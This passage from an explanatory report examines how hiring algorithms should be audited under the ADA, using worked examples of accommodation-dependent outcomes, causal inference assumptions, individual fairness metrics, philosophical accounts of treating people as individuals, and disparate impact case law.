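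X is all the information the program has about an applicant. Suppose an applicant with PTSD has a 0.3 chance of doing the job well in the insurer's open-plan office and a 0.8 chance in a quiet room. The insurer's threshold is 0.5.

P(Y(0) = 1 | X) = 0.3, which is below 0.5

P(Y(a) = 1 | X) = 0.8, which is above 0.5

A program calibrated to Y(0) gives her a score of 0.3 and rejects her. Because the ADA protects people who can do the job "with or without" reasonable accommodation, a better score would be her highest chance of success under any conditions the employer would have to provide:

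Q(X) = the largest value of P(Y(a) = 1 | X), where a is either no accommodation or any reasonable accommodation that would not cause undue hardship

For this applicant, Q is at least 0.8. The insurer does not have to lower its threshold for her, because with a quiet room she meets the same 0.5 threshold that applies to everyone else. It may also hire someone with a chance above 0.8. The formula is an approximation, because the law does not specify a probability.

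The next table puts her in a larger pool of 100 applicants who have PTSD and 1,000 who have no disability. In each group, half score 0.8 and half score 0.3. A quiet room helps only the applicants with PTSD who scored 0.3.

| Group | Score | Decision | Applicants | Would do well without accommodation | Would do well in a quiet room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.8 | Interview | 50 | 40 | 40 |
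| PTSD | 0.3 | Reject | 50 | 15 | 40 |
| No disability | 0.8 | Interview | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| No disability | 0.3 | Reject | 500 | 150 | 150 |

An auditor who uses Y(0) as the outcome finds nothing wrong. The selection rate is 50% in both groups. In each group, 80% of the people who score 0.8 would do well, and 30% of those who score 0.3 would, so the program is exactly calibrated. The true-positive rate is 73% in both groups (40/55 and 400/550), and the false-positive rate is 22% in both (10/45 and 100/450).

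With the quiet room, 80 of the applicants with PTSD would do the job well, but the program interviews only 40 of them. Their true-positive rate is 50%, compared with 73% for applicants without a disability. Calibration fails too, since 80% of the applicants with PTSD who scored 0.3 would succeed.

Making the program more accurate would not solve the problem. Suppose it predicted Y(0) perfectly and interviewed exactly the 55 applicants with PTSD and the 550 others who would do well without accommodation. Both groups would have a selection rate of 55%, a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero. The program would still reject 25 applicants with PTSD who could do the job well in a quiet room, assuming a quiet room never makes anyone's work worse.

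### Parity that vanished

The choice of outcome has also reversed the result of an audit on real data. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier experiment on age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 fictional résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés described comparable skills and experience, but employers called back middle-aged applicants 18% less often than young ones, and applicants in their mid-sixties 35% less often.

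Sariola and colleagues trained programs to imitate the employers, then tried a common remedy for bias. They randomly deleted rejected older applicants from the training data until younger and older applicants had the same callback rate. They measured fairness as the younger group's false-positive rate minus the older group's. A false positive is an applicant the program selected but the employers did not call back.

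One type of program favored younger applicants by 3.8 percentage points without the remedy, but seemed to favor older applicants by 3.1 points with it.

That measure treated the employers' decisions as correct, although the experiment had shown that they were biased. Because the résumés were comparable, employers who ignored age would have called back both groups at about the same rate. The researchers estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback, then changed the decisions that age had most likely determined until the two rates were equal. Measured against these corrected decisions, the program that had seemed to favor older applicants favored younger ones by 4.2 points. The gap for a neural network was 9.5 points. When the researchers also used corrected decisions to train the first type of program, its gap fell to 1.7 points and it became slightly less accurate.

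The corrected decisions are still estimates, because nobody can know which fictional applicants would have been good employees. The experiment also covered only age and four kinds of job. But the direction of the error is a serious concern for anyone who audits a hiring program by comparing its results with an employer's past decisions.

The same method would solve only part of the problem for disability. It works because the applicants are equally good under ordinary conditions, so any difference in callbacks is unjustified. Ameri and colleagues met this requirement in their experiment with accounting jobs by choosing disabilities unlikely to affect productivity. The applicant with PTSD does not meet it, because she would do worse than others in the open-plan office. Fictional applicants also never start work, so an experiment with résumés cannot measure how anyone performs with accommodation.

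### Why performance with accommodation is rarely on record

To audit its program against Y(a), the insurer would need records of people who worked with accommodation a. It has none for blind clerks, because its game rejected every blind applicant.

Even when disabled people are hired, their performance records seldom mention accommodations. The medical details of a request go into a separate file, and a manager who lets someone move to a quieter desk may never write it down. A developer who trains a program on performance reviews will therefore mix people who had accommodations with people who needed them and went without.

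Suppose the insurer gave quiet rooms to a share p of its past clerks who were like the applicant with PTSD. The share of them who did well, and so the score that the program learns to give her, is

0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × p

If the insurer accommodated 10% of them, her score is 0.35 and the program rejects her. If it accommodated half, her score is 0.55 and she gets an interview. The decision changes at 40%. Her ability is the same in both cases, but in the first she loses the interview because the insurer failed to accommodate other people.

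*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a general fault of programs that predict risk, which are usually trained on outcomes that past decisions affected. In one example, teachers use a program to predict which students will fail an exam without tutoring. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Even a perfect program will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it correctly identified were tutored and passed.

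A fairness correction based on such records can do harm. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups, one of which was more likely to receive a helpful treatment. They began with a program for identifying people who would have a bad outcome without treatment. Its false-negative rate, calculated from its scores, was 50% for both groups. They then applied a standard method that equalizes error rates on the recorded outcomes. The false-negative rate rose to 58% in the group that had received more treatment and to 64% in the other. An employer that adjusted its program to fit records of unequal accommodation could do similar harm.

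The best accommodation also depends on the person. One clerk with PTSD may need headphones, another a desk facing the door, and a third permission to work from home. If the insurer had 40 such clerks, split evenly among four accommodations, it would have ten records for each accommodation. Those ten clerks might also differ in their symptoms, experience and duties.

### What causal inference can recover

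Causal inference is a set of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened under different conditions. Coston and colleagues use it to estimate outcomes without treatment, which suits a school deciding who needs a tutor. For disability law, an auditor would have to estimate outcomes with treatment, the treatment being an accommodation. The assumptions are much the same. If A is the accommodation a clerk actually had, they are:

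- **Consistency:** Y = Y(a) for every clerk who had accommodation a. The accommodation must mean the same thing for everyone, and one clerk's accommodation must not affect another clerk's work.
- **Exchangeability:** Y(a) is independent of A, given X. Among clerks with the same records, those who had the accommodation would have done no better or worse with it than the others.
- **Positivity:** P(A = a | X) > 0. Every type of person in the audit had some chance of getting the accommodation.

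Under these assumptions, P(Y(a) = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, A = a). The insurer can use the records of clerks who had a quiet room to estimate how similar clerks would do in one. To apply the estimate to applicants, it must also assume that they resemble the clerks it hired.

Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose the insurer has employed 200 clerks with PTSD, and experienced clerks found it easier to get a quiet room.

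| Clerks with PTSD | In a quiet room | Did well | In the open office | Did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 30 | 27 (90%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| New | 10 | 5 (50%) | 110 | 22 (20%) |
| All | 40 | 32 (80%) | 160 | 52 (32.5%) |

From the bottom row, a quiet room seems to raise the success rate by 47.5 points. Among clerks with the same experience, it raises it by 30. If all 200 had quiet rooms, the estimated success rate would be

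(80 × 0.90 + 120 × 0.50) / 200 = 66%

This is well below the 80% in the bottom row. The insurer can make the correction only if it recorded experience. Other differences could bias the figure in the opposite direction, for example if the clerks who asked for quiet rooms had the most severe symptoms. The correction assumes that no such differences remain, and as Coston and colleagues note, nobody can test this assumption with the data.

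Positivity fails completely for the blind applicants because the insurer has never employed anyone like them. Coston and colleagues suggest filtering out cases in which staff were almost certain to make the same decision, since a prediction adds little there. In a disability audit, this filter would remove the people the employer never accommodated, who are the most likely to have a claim.

These methods can be valuable when the records are good. Coston and colleagues tested them on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. An ordinary program underestimated the risk in cases where an investigation had helped. If staff had investigated the half of calls it rated riskiest, they would have caught just over half of the cases in which the authorities later removed a child from home. With a program that predicted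 the risk if no one investigated, they would have caught 73%. But the county had detailed records of every call and knew which ones its staff had investigated, and few employers have comparable records on accommodations.

An experiment would avoid the problem of exchangeability. The insurer could pay volunteers to process sample claims with and without headphones, in random order, which would come close to showing both potential outcomes for the same person. It could not lawfully run the experiment by withholding accommodations from clerks entitled to them.

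### Limits that more data cannot remove

Causal inference produces averages for people with the same records, and some questions about individuals stay open however much data there is. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) proposes that a decision maker should treat people alike if the decision would affect them alike. Its example is a judge who detains or releases people awaiting trial. In each of two groups, the judge detains 80% of those who would commit a new crime either way, 50% of those who would do so only if released, and 20% of those who would not do so either way. The judge is fair by this standard. But among people who did commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60% of one group and 50% of the other, because the groups contained different mixes of people. An auditor using recorded outcomes would therefore call the judge unfair.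 Measuring the wrong outcome can make a fair process look biased, as well as hide a violation.

Nobody can observe how the same person would behave both if detained and if released. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* proves that, in general, principal fairness cannot be evaluated even with unlimited data. Imai and Jiang make more progress by assuming that detention never makes anyone more likely to commit a crime.

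The insurer has the same difficulty with the 50 applicants with PTSD whom it rejected. It might learn that 15 would do well in the open office and 40 in a quiet room, but not how many would do well in both. That number could be from 5 to 15, so between 25 and 35 applicants would do well only in a quiet room. If a quiet room never makes anyone perform worse, the number is 25. The insurer can decide whom to interview without knowing this number, because each applicant's chance of success with accommodation is enough.

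*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) distinguishes these methods from another kind with a similar name. The best-known form of counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. Researchers find it hard to say what that means for race or gender, which shape a person's whole life.

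For disability, it is also wrong to compare the applicant with a hypothetical version of herself without the disability. A trucking company that rejects a blind applicant for a driving job would probably have hired her if she could see, so its decision fails that test. But the rejection is lawful if no accommodation would let her drive safely. The ADA requires the employer to consider her as a blind person with whatever accommodations it could reasonably provide.

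### Is accommodation a form of antidiscrimination?

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether accommodation is part of equal treatment or something extra, so replacing Y(0) with Y(a) is more than a technical correction. *Antidiscrimination and Accommodation* (Jolls, 2001) describes the usual view, in which antidiscrimination law prohibits treating similar people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, while a duty to accommodate gives some people additional benefits because of their particular needs. Many observers therefore consider accommodation a different, broader and often less legitimate kind of law.

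Mark Kelman defended a version of this distinction in 2001. He argued that people have a strong claim to be judged by what they would add to an employer's business after costs. Someone who wants the employer to disregard the cost of an accommodation is, in his view, asking for a share of society's resources, and that request competes with other people's needs. Suppose two applicants would each do work worth $60,000 a year to the insurer, but one needs equipment that costs $2,000 a year. An insurer that prefers the other applicant is responding to a real difference in cost. The ADA forbids this unless the expense would be an undue hardship, but Kelman would call the rule redistribution. Pamela Karlan and George Rutherglen had argued in 1996 that reasonable accommodation is a form of affirmative action, because the employer must treat a person differently because of their disability.

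Jolls replies that ordinary antidiscrimination law already does much of this. Under disparate impact doctrine, an employer may have to give up a grooming rule or a hiring test even if the change costs money. For example, a ban on beards disproportionately affects Black men, who are more likely to have a skin condition that makes shaving painful, and exempting them looks very much like an accommodation. Even the ban on intentional discrimination can impose costs, since an employer cannot refuse to hire women because it expects them to be more expensive on average.

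*Same Struggle, Different Difference* (Stein, 2004) goes further and argues that ADA accommodations are consistent with earlier antidiscrimination measures, because both challenge workplace norms that employers treat as natural and make employers pay to change them. The insurer chose an open-plan office and a visual game, and neither is inherent to processing claims.

The two sides would design different metrics. If Jolls and Stein are right, Y(0) is a biased outcome, like the callbacks in the age experiment, because it reflects the employer's choice of working conditions. An auditor should then compute error rates on Y(a) and treat any gap as evidence of discrimination.

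If Kelman, Karlan and Rutherglen are right, Y(0) is a legitimate measure of productivity, and equalized odds on Y(0) shows whether the employer treats equally productive people alike. The auditor would then need a separate check, for each rejected disabled applicant, of whether some accommodation would raise their chance of success above the threshold, and at what cost.

The separate check has a practical advantage because an employer must know the cost of an accommodation to claim undue hardship. But Y(0) alone is not enough on either view, because the ADA defines a failure to accommodate as discrimination, regardless of how scholars classify it.

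The disagreement matters more for people without disabilities. Suppose another applicant has no disability but is easily distracted, and has the same 0.3 chance of doing well in the open office and 0.8 chance in a quiet room. The ADA entitles only the applicant with PTSD to the quiet room. Kelman's side can point out that the law treats two equally productive people differently. An auditor would have to use Y(a) for the applicant with PTSD and Y(0) for the other, and so can't apply the metric without knowing who has a disability.

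The insurer could avoid choosing between the two applicants by making the whole office quieter. This would help the applicant with PTSD without requiring her to disclose anything, and it would help the easily distracted applicant, who has no legal right to ask for it. Stein and Waterstone (2006) complain that lawsuits over individual accommodations, such as ramps and computer screens, have "all but eclipsed" challenges to the workplace norms that exclude disabled people as a group. An audit that found a large difference between Y(0) and Y(a) for many applicants would help identify those norms.

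## What it means to assess someone as an individual

The ADA's standard is what one person can do, but a program can only estimate that from what other people have done. When the insurer's program gives the applicant with PTSD a 0.3 chance of doing the job well, that figure means about 30% of past clerks with similar records did well. A doctor who wrote a letter about her would also reason from earlier patients. If every prediction generalizes from other people, individualized assessment can't mean judging without generalizations, and computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several other definitions.

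### Similar people, similar decisions

The best-known technical answer is individual fairness, the requirement that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote it as a condition that must hold for every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 (interchangeable) to 1 (completely different). M(x) is the set of probabilities that the program gives person x each possible decision, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. When the only decisions are an interview and a rejection, D is the difference between the two people's chances of an interview. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

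This rules out most sharp cutoffs. If the insurer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.51 has a 100% chance of an interview and one who scores 0.49 has no chance. The condition allows a gap that large only if the two applicants are completely different for the purposes of the job. To comply, the insurer would have to raise the chance of an interview gradually with the score, for example by drawing lots among applicants near the threshold.

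Many programs satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance, and Dwork and colleagues show how to find the one that minimizes the decision maker's expected loss. They also explain that demographic parity is not enough, because an organization could meet it by choosing the least suitable members of a group, perhaps to make the whole group look unsuitable.

Trewin pointed out that individual fairness has an important advantage for disability, because an auditor can check whether similar applicants received similar treatment without knowing which of them are disabled. Trewin also suggested testing programs on records that represent people with a wide range of disabilities.

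Whether the decisions are fair then depends on the similarity metric, d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying this metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and they expect that in practice it will be society's "current best approximation" to the truth. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it.

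A timed test shows how the choice of d can go wrong. Suppose two applicants for the claims job take an online test of 50 questions, and each answers 40 correctly. The sighted applicant takes 20 minutes, and the blind applicant takes 80 because the site works badly with her screen reader. The program gives the sighted applicant a 90% chance of an interview and the blind applicant a 20% chance, so D is 0.7.

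If d compares the share of correct answers, it is zero, and the program clearly violates the condition. But suppose d compares correct answers per minute, as a share of the fastest applicant's rate. The sighted applicant is the fastest, at 2 per minute, and the blind applicant manages 0.5:

d = |2/2 − 0.5/2| = 0.75

Since 0.7 is less than 0.75, the program passes. The inaccessible site lowered the blind applicant's chances, and including her slowness in the metric then justified the lower chances. Trewin warned that using test-taking time in the metric could introduce bias in this way. The condition only limits how differently a program may treat people who are close together, so it gives little protection to someone the metric places far from everyone else.

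Leaving time out can also be wrong, since speed may be essential for an emergency dispatcher. Whoever designs the distance measure d must first decide what the job requires. For the applicant with PTSD, they must also decide whether to compare people as they would work in the open office or as they would work with reasonable accommodation. To measure distance with accommodation, an auditor would first have to answer most of the legal question.

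The framework lets an auditor calculate d from information the program lacks. The insurer could give a few applicants an accessible, untimed sample of claims work, use their results as the measure of similarity, and check whether its program treats people with similar results alike.

### Learning the distance

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, call the difficulty of obtaining d a bottleneck that has prevented wide use of individual fairness. They propose learning it from experts' answers to questions such as "is X-ray i more similar to X-ray j or to X-ray k?" Experts tend to find such comparisons easier than putting a number on each pair. The method allows for mistakes by assuming that

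P(expert answers k) = exp(d(i, j)²) / (exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²))

If j and k are equally far from i, the expert is equally likely to pick either as more similar to i. If the squared distance to j is larger by 2, the expert picks k about 88% of the time. The method looks for the weights on the recorded features that best explain all the answers. In experiments, a program trained to be fair under the learned distance was similarly fair under the true one.

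The paper's main example is diagnosing pneumonia, and its formulation of the problem does not include disability. In hiring, the method would learn whatever the experts believe, so if recruiters think slow test-takers are weak candidates, it would put a large weight on time. It also uses the same weights for everybody. Even if the records showed who used a screen reader, the method could at best subtract one average delay from every screen reader user's time, although some screen readers work much better with a site than others.

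Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, calculate similarity from the recorded features instead. They extend a 2025 method by Waller and colleagues, which compared each person's yes-or-no result with the average for their nearest neighbors. In the new version, closer neighbors count for more and the predictions can be numbers:

unfairness score = |person's prediction − weighted average of the neighbors' predictions|

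This produces a figure for one person, which could help an auditor decide whose case to look at. But the blind applicant's nearest neighbors in the insurer's data may be other people who could not play the game. If she and they all scored 0.2, her unfairness score is zero. Someone with no neighbors also gets zero, because the method then compares that person only with themselves. Zhao and Ng recognize this and report separately how many people have neighbors. They could widen the search until everyone had neighbors, but those neighbors might not be meaningfully similar. Their setup also does not consider disability, although people with rare disabilities are among the most likely to have no neighbors.

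### Schauer's challenge

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubted that treating people as individuals is fundamentally different from generalizing about them. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, begins with an accident in Massachusetts. One night in 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road. She could not identify the bus, but only one company had a license to run buses on that route. The state's highest court ruled that a jury could not consider her claim, because favorable odds were not "direct" evidence.

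Schauer thinks the court was wrong about direct evidence in two ways. First, direct evidence can be less reliable than statistics. If Smith had glimpsed the company's name in fog, without her glasses and from 300 feet away, the jury would almost certainly have heard the case. Second, direct evidence also depends on generalizations. Schauer imagines a blind passenger who testifies that the vehicle sounded like a bus. The passenger is relying on past experience, in which most things that sounded like that were buses, and Schauer thinks sight works the same way. He accepts that some judgments are more particular than others, but he considers this a difference of degree and sees no reason to assume that the more particular judgment is more accurate or morally better.

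Much of this applies to hiring, where a good reference is useful because people who did well in one job usually do well in the next. A recruiter who meets a blind applicant and doubts she could handle the paperwork is making an individual judgment, but it may well be worse than a program's. If Schauer is right, treating people as individuals only means using finer categories, and a program with 500 features does that better than one with five.

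One of his own examples suggests what this leaves out. In a puzzle made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of a town's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. The taxi was more likely green (59%), because green taxis are so common and the witness would mistake a fifth of them for blue. But the testimony raised the probability of a blue taxi from 15% to 41%, and a witness who was right more than 85% of the time would have raised it above half.

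The same arithmetic applies to an applicant whom a program scores at 0.2 and who then completes a sample of claims work. Suppose that 90% of people who would do the job well pass the sample, and 15% of the others do. If she passes, her chance of doing the job well is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.6

That is above the insurer's threshold. As Schauer would point out, the percentages all come from other people. But the calculation also required her own result on the sample, which the program had no way to collect.

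*Generalizing Disability* (Stein, 2004) extends the framework of Schauer's book to employment under the ADA, which the book does not discuss. Stein starts from a 1949 article by Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek, who accepted that laws must classify people but worried about over-inclusive rules, which also catch "the innocent bystander". A pass mark is over-inclusive if it screens out disabled people who could do the job.

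### Evidence and autonomy

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that decision makers will use statistics. His 2011 definition, which Munch and Knudsen quote in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, is that a decision maker treats someone as an individual if, and only if, all the relevant information that is reasonably available informs the treatment, whether or not it is statistical.

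To meet this standard, a scoring system would have to accept information that its designers did not plan for. If an applicant explains that her employment gap was for cancer treatment, the explanation is relevant and available, but a chatbot that reads only the dates ignores it. However, the ADA bars employers from asking for a diagnosis before a conditional offer, even if it is relevant. Lippert-Rasmussen could reply that information is not reasonably available if collecting it would be illegal.

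Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor, objects that this is a general duty to be careful with evidence, which does not explain what is distinctively wrong with failing to treat a person as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he argues that treating people as individuals means respecting something important about them, and does not require avoiding generalizations. His later article about race and the US Constitution, *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, identifies what must be respected as autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. In his view, a decision maker must take account of a person's "self-defining choices" and be suitably humble about predicting what that person will do.

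On this account, respect never requires a decision maker to ignore true and relevant facts, and it can even require them to consider someone's group. Where racial bias is common, for example, a decision maker may need to know a person's race to understand what their achievements show about them. The same reasoning applies to disability. A disabled person's steady work record may be more impressive if several employers refused to accommodate them.

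Eidelson's account would require a scoring system to give weight to an applicant's choices, such as training for claims work, and not to treat the behavior of similar people as decisive. The account provides a good objection to a program that rejects an applicant with depression because other people with depression quit. It is less useful to the blind applicant, because her result in the visual game did not reflect her choices. The insurer would have wronged her even if she had just left school and had no record to overlook.

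Munch and Knudsen think autonomy is the wrong concept, because wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy but does not obviously disregard their individuality. They prefer a duty to recognize people as agents who act on their own beliefs and intentions, sometimes as members of groups that act together. Beeghly (2018) argues in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that neither Lippert-Rasmussen's principle nor Eidelson's can fully explain when stereotyping is wrong. She also shows that treating someone as a mere example of a type can be harmless, as when a lost child runs to a stranger in a store uniform.

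These accounts disagree about why it is wrong to ignore what an applicant could tell an employer. But they are all about how to perceive and judge people, so an employer might follow one of them perfectly and still never offer an accommodation such as a quiet room.

### The right to be an exception

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a standard for automated decisions. Under this standard, a decision maker may not presume that a program suits a particular person, however accurate it is on average. Before making a decision that harms someone, the decision maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, with more care the greater the possible harm. One model for the standard is *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a sentence that severe requires considering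 the individual's character and record.

The right requires the decision maker to assess the harm that the decision could do, show that the program is individualized enough for those stakes, and show that the decision takes proper account of the remaining uncertainty. If a human makes the final decision, the program must communicate the uncertainty to that person meaningfully.

Cen and Raghavan distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no information available at the time could remove. For example, an employer can't know when hiring a clerk whether the clerk's manager will leave in March. Cen and Raghavan also imagine an extreme case in which everything knowable about a newborn is used to decide whether to confine the child for life as a future murderer. No amount of detail would justify the confinement, because too much about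 the child's life is still undetermined.

More detail can even increase uncertainty. Among the insurer's 160 clerks with PTSD in the open office, the success rate of 32.5% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Using four yes-or-no facts about each clerk, the insurer can divide them into 16 groups averaging ten clerks each. Each group's success rate then reflects people more like the applicant, but its margin of error is typically about 29 points.

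A decision maker can violate the right without making a mistake. A judge who decided sentences by tossing a coin would sometimes reach the correct one, but the method would still be unacceptable. Judging the method rather than the outcome suits hiring, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. An employer that took proper care does not violate the right merely by rejecting someone who would have done well.

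It is harder to say how much certainty a rejection requires. Cen and Raghavan leave measuring harm to other work, including the EU AI Act's risk categories. They point out that a popular program can repeat the same error everywhere, which can make a rejection more serious than it may seem on its own. If ten employers each had a 70% chance of rejecting an applicant and decided independently, the chance that all ten would reject her is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If they all relied on the same program and the same data, that chance could be as high as 70%.

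Erring on the side of less harm is also difficult when either decision may cause harm, as in hiring a driver, or when places are scarce. An employer with 20 interviews for 1,000 applicants has to reject most of them, however uncertain it is about their scores, so the right cannot guarantee an interview to everyone whose score is uncertain. It could more realistically stop an employer from relying on the score alone when the program has little information about people like the applicant.

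Cen and Raghavan suggest enforcing the right through a procedure like the one for disparate impact under Title VII. The person complaining would show that the decision maker failed one of the three conditions. The decision maker could reply that a change would take significant resources or disproportionately harm others, and the person could then propose a better procedure. This would protect a disabled applicant less than the ADA, which makes the employer prove that reasonable accommodation would not solve the problem. But it would also cover people without disabilities whom a program misjudges.

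Cen and Raghavan also noted in 2022 that a judge can consider an unexpected fact about a defendant, while most programs accept only fixed inputs. Language models are less limited in this way. A model that reads cover letters can process an explanation that no developer anticipated, though it may give it too much or too little weight.

### The institutions around the decision

All these proposals aim to improve particular decisions. Bennett and Keyes (2019) argue in *What is the Point of Fairness?* that this goal is too narrow because it leaves unchanged the institutions that disadvantage disabled people.

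Bennett and Keyes give the example of software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and behavior. Developers train it on children who already have a diagnosis, and doctors are known to miss autism more often in girls and in some ethnic minorities. Someone concerned with fairness would ask for more varied training data, but Bennett and Keyes argue that even if the software were equally accurate for everyone, it would strengthen the idea that only a formal diagnosis makes a person legitimately autistic. That would give psychiatrists more power over autistic people, for whom a diagnosis can have serious consequences, including harmful therapies.

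Their other example is software that describes the world to blind people. Such software often fails to recognize household objects from poorer or non-Western homes, and better data could help. But the software would still move judgment from the user to a commercial product, and could help justify surveillance technology.

The objection also applies to individual assessment, since the applicant with PTSD may get a quiet room only if a doctor vouches for her. In *Accommodating Every Body*, Stein, Silvers and colleagues (2014) would remove much of that gatekeeping by extending accommodation to everyone who can work and needs it for meaningful access to a job, whether or not they count as disabled.

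Relying on individual requests also carries a risk. Shapiro (2013), in *Labor Goals and Antidiscrimination Norms*, warns that individualized treatment can conflict with the labor movement's goal of limiting employers' discretion, and suggests considering alternatives such as disparate-impact liability before extending the ADA's model to other workplace law.

The main reply to Bennett and Keyes is that a person who has been rejected needs a prompt remedy. Casey Martin needed a golf cart in time for the qualifying tournament, regardless of any wider problems in professional golf. Bennett and Keyes themselves call applying fairness "an improvement over inaction". Their argument is strongest against employers or developers who treat a fair score as sufficient, but it gives the blind applicant no reason to withdraw her request for an accessible game.

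### Features, evidence and conditions

A vendor that promises individual assessment may mean using more features about a person, considering evidence that the person supplies, or changing the conditions of assessment. These approaches lead to very different results for the applicant with PTSD.

The insurer could add features such as her typing speed and the wording of her résumé. Her score might move from 0.3 to 0.28 or 0.34, and it might be a better estimate of how she would do in the open office.

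She could also supply evidence, such as good reviews from three years of processing claims in a quiet office. Because the reviews mainly reflect how well she works without distractions, a program that predicts performance in the open office may correctly give them little weight. The insurer therefore has to consider them separately.

Changing the conditions would mean giving her a quiet room, and perhaps a quieter setting for the test. The reviews help show that the room would work, but only the room would make her more likely to do the job well.

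Disability law generally requires employers to consider a person's own evidence and to make reasonable changes in conditions. The PGA Tour refused to do either for Martin. Adding more features to a model does neither, so a vendor that responds to a screen-out complaint by collecting more data on every applicant has probably not addressed the complaint.

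## Where disability law does count groups

The ADA focuses on what one person can do, but it also addresses groups. The screen-out paragraph, (b)(6), covers tests that screen out or tend to screen out a class of disabled people. Another paragraph, (b)(3), forbids employers to use "standards, criteria, or methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating on the basis of disability. A method of administration, such as having every applicant play the same timed game, affects people through its general operation, so evidence about many applicants is relevant.

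The Supreme Court confirmed in *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003) that workers can bring disparate impact claims under the ADA. Joel Hernandez had resigned from a missile manufacturer after testing positive for cocaine. More than two years later he asked for his job back, and the company refused, citing a rule against rehiring people who had left because of misconduct. The rule was neutral, but it could disproportionately exclude people who had recovered from an addiction. Hernandez made this argument too late for the courts to consider it. If he had made it in time, figures on how many recovering addicts the rule excluded would have been useful evidence.

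### Claims about public services

The leading case outside employment arose from a Tennessee plan to save money on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The state would pay for 14 days of hospital care a year for each patient instead of 20. In the most recent year, 27.4% of disabled Medicaid patients who went to the hospital needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of other patients.

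The new limit would therefore have fully covered 72.6% of disabled patients and 92.2% of other patients, an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. By the same figures, disabled patients would have been 3.5 times as likely to exhaust their coverage.

In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court unanimously let the cut go ahead, rejecting the patients' claim under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. Justice Thurgood Marshall accepted that discrimination against disabled people comes mostly from "thoughtlessness and indifference", so a law limited to deliberate discrimination would miss much of it. But he reasoned that if every unequal effect were suspect, a state would have to study how each of its decisions affected every kind of disability. The Court therefore assumed that Section 504 covers some disparate impacts, and considered whether disabled patients still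 had "meaningful access" to the benefit. It found that they did, because the benefit was 14 days of care, which they could use as fully as anyone else, and the state had never promised to meet each patient's needs.

*Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District* (2021) involved a stronger claim. Two blind students, Roy Payan and Portia Mason, complained that textbooks, websites, library databases and a mathematics program did not work with their screen readers. The Ninth Circuit held that people can sue over disparate impact under Section 504 and Title II of the ADA, which covers state and local government.

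The court also distinguished disparate impact claims from accommodation claims. A disparate impact claim challenges a policy or practice, usually to make the service more accessible to everyone with the same difficulty. An accommodation claim concerns what one person needed and asked for. The trial court had treated all the students' complaints as disparate impact claims, and the appeals court sent the case back partly because some were individual.

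The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion about Section 504 in *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019). A man with HIV sued over an insurance rule that restricted where he could get his medication. The court held that the act's ban on discrimination "solely by reason of" disability does not cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the disagreement in a similar case against the pharmacy chain CVS, but the parties dropped it in 2021. A federally funded program whose software shuts out blind people could therefore face a disparate impact suit under Section 504 in California but not in Tennessee.

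### Why class actions are hard to bring

Disabled workers who want to challenge a policy together face another obstacle. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a court allows this only if it can answer the important questions for all of them at once.

UPS employees alleged that the company would not let people return from medical leave until they were "100 percent healed". A trial judge certified a nationwide class, reasoning that such a policy is unlawful in itself because it replaces individual assessment with a blanket rule. The Third Circuit reversed in *Hohider v. United Parcel Service* (2009). The ADA protects "qualified" individuals, so a court cannot find that UPS discriminated against an employee until it knows what the job involved, what the employee could still do, and whether a reasonable accommodation would have helped. A driver with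 a back injury and an office worker recovering from cancer would need separate hearings.

*Harris v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2020) ended similarly. The railroad required workers who had certain health problems, such as a seizure or a heart attack, to report them and undergo a fitness review, and it removed some of them from their jobs as a result. The trial court certified a class of more than 7,000 people. The Eighth Circuit reversed the certification because the workers held many different jobs, and whether the policy was justified depended on the job. A seizure, for example, is more dangerous in the cab of a train than at a desk. Many of the workers then sued individually.

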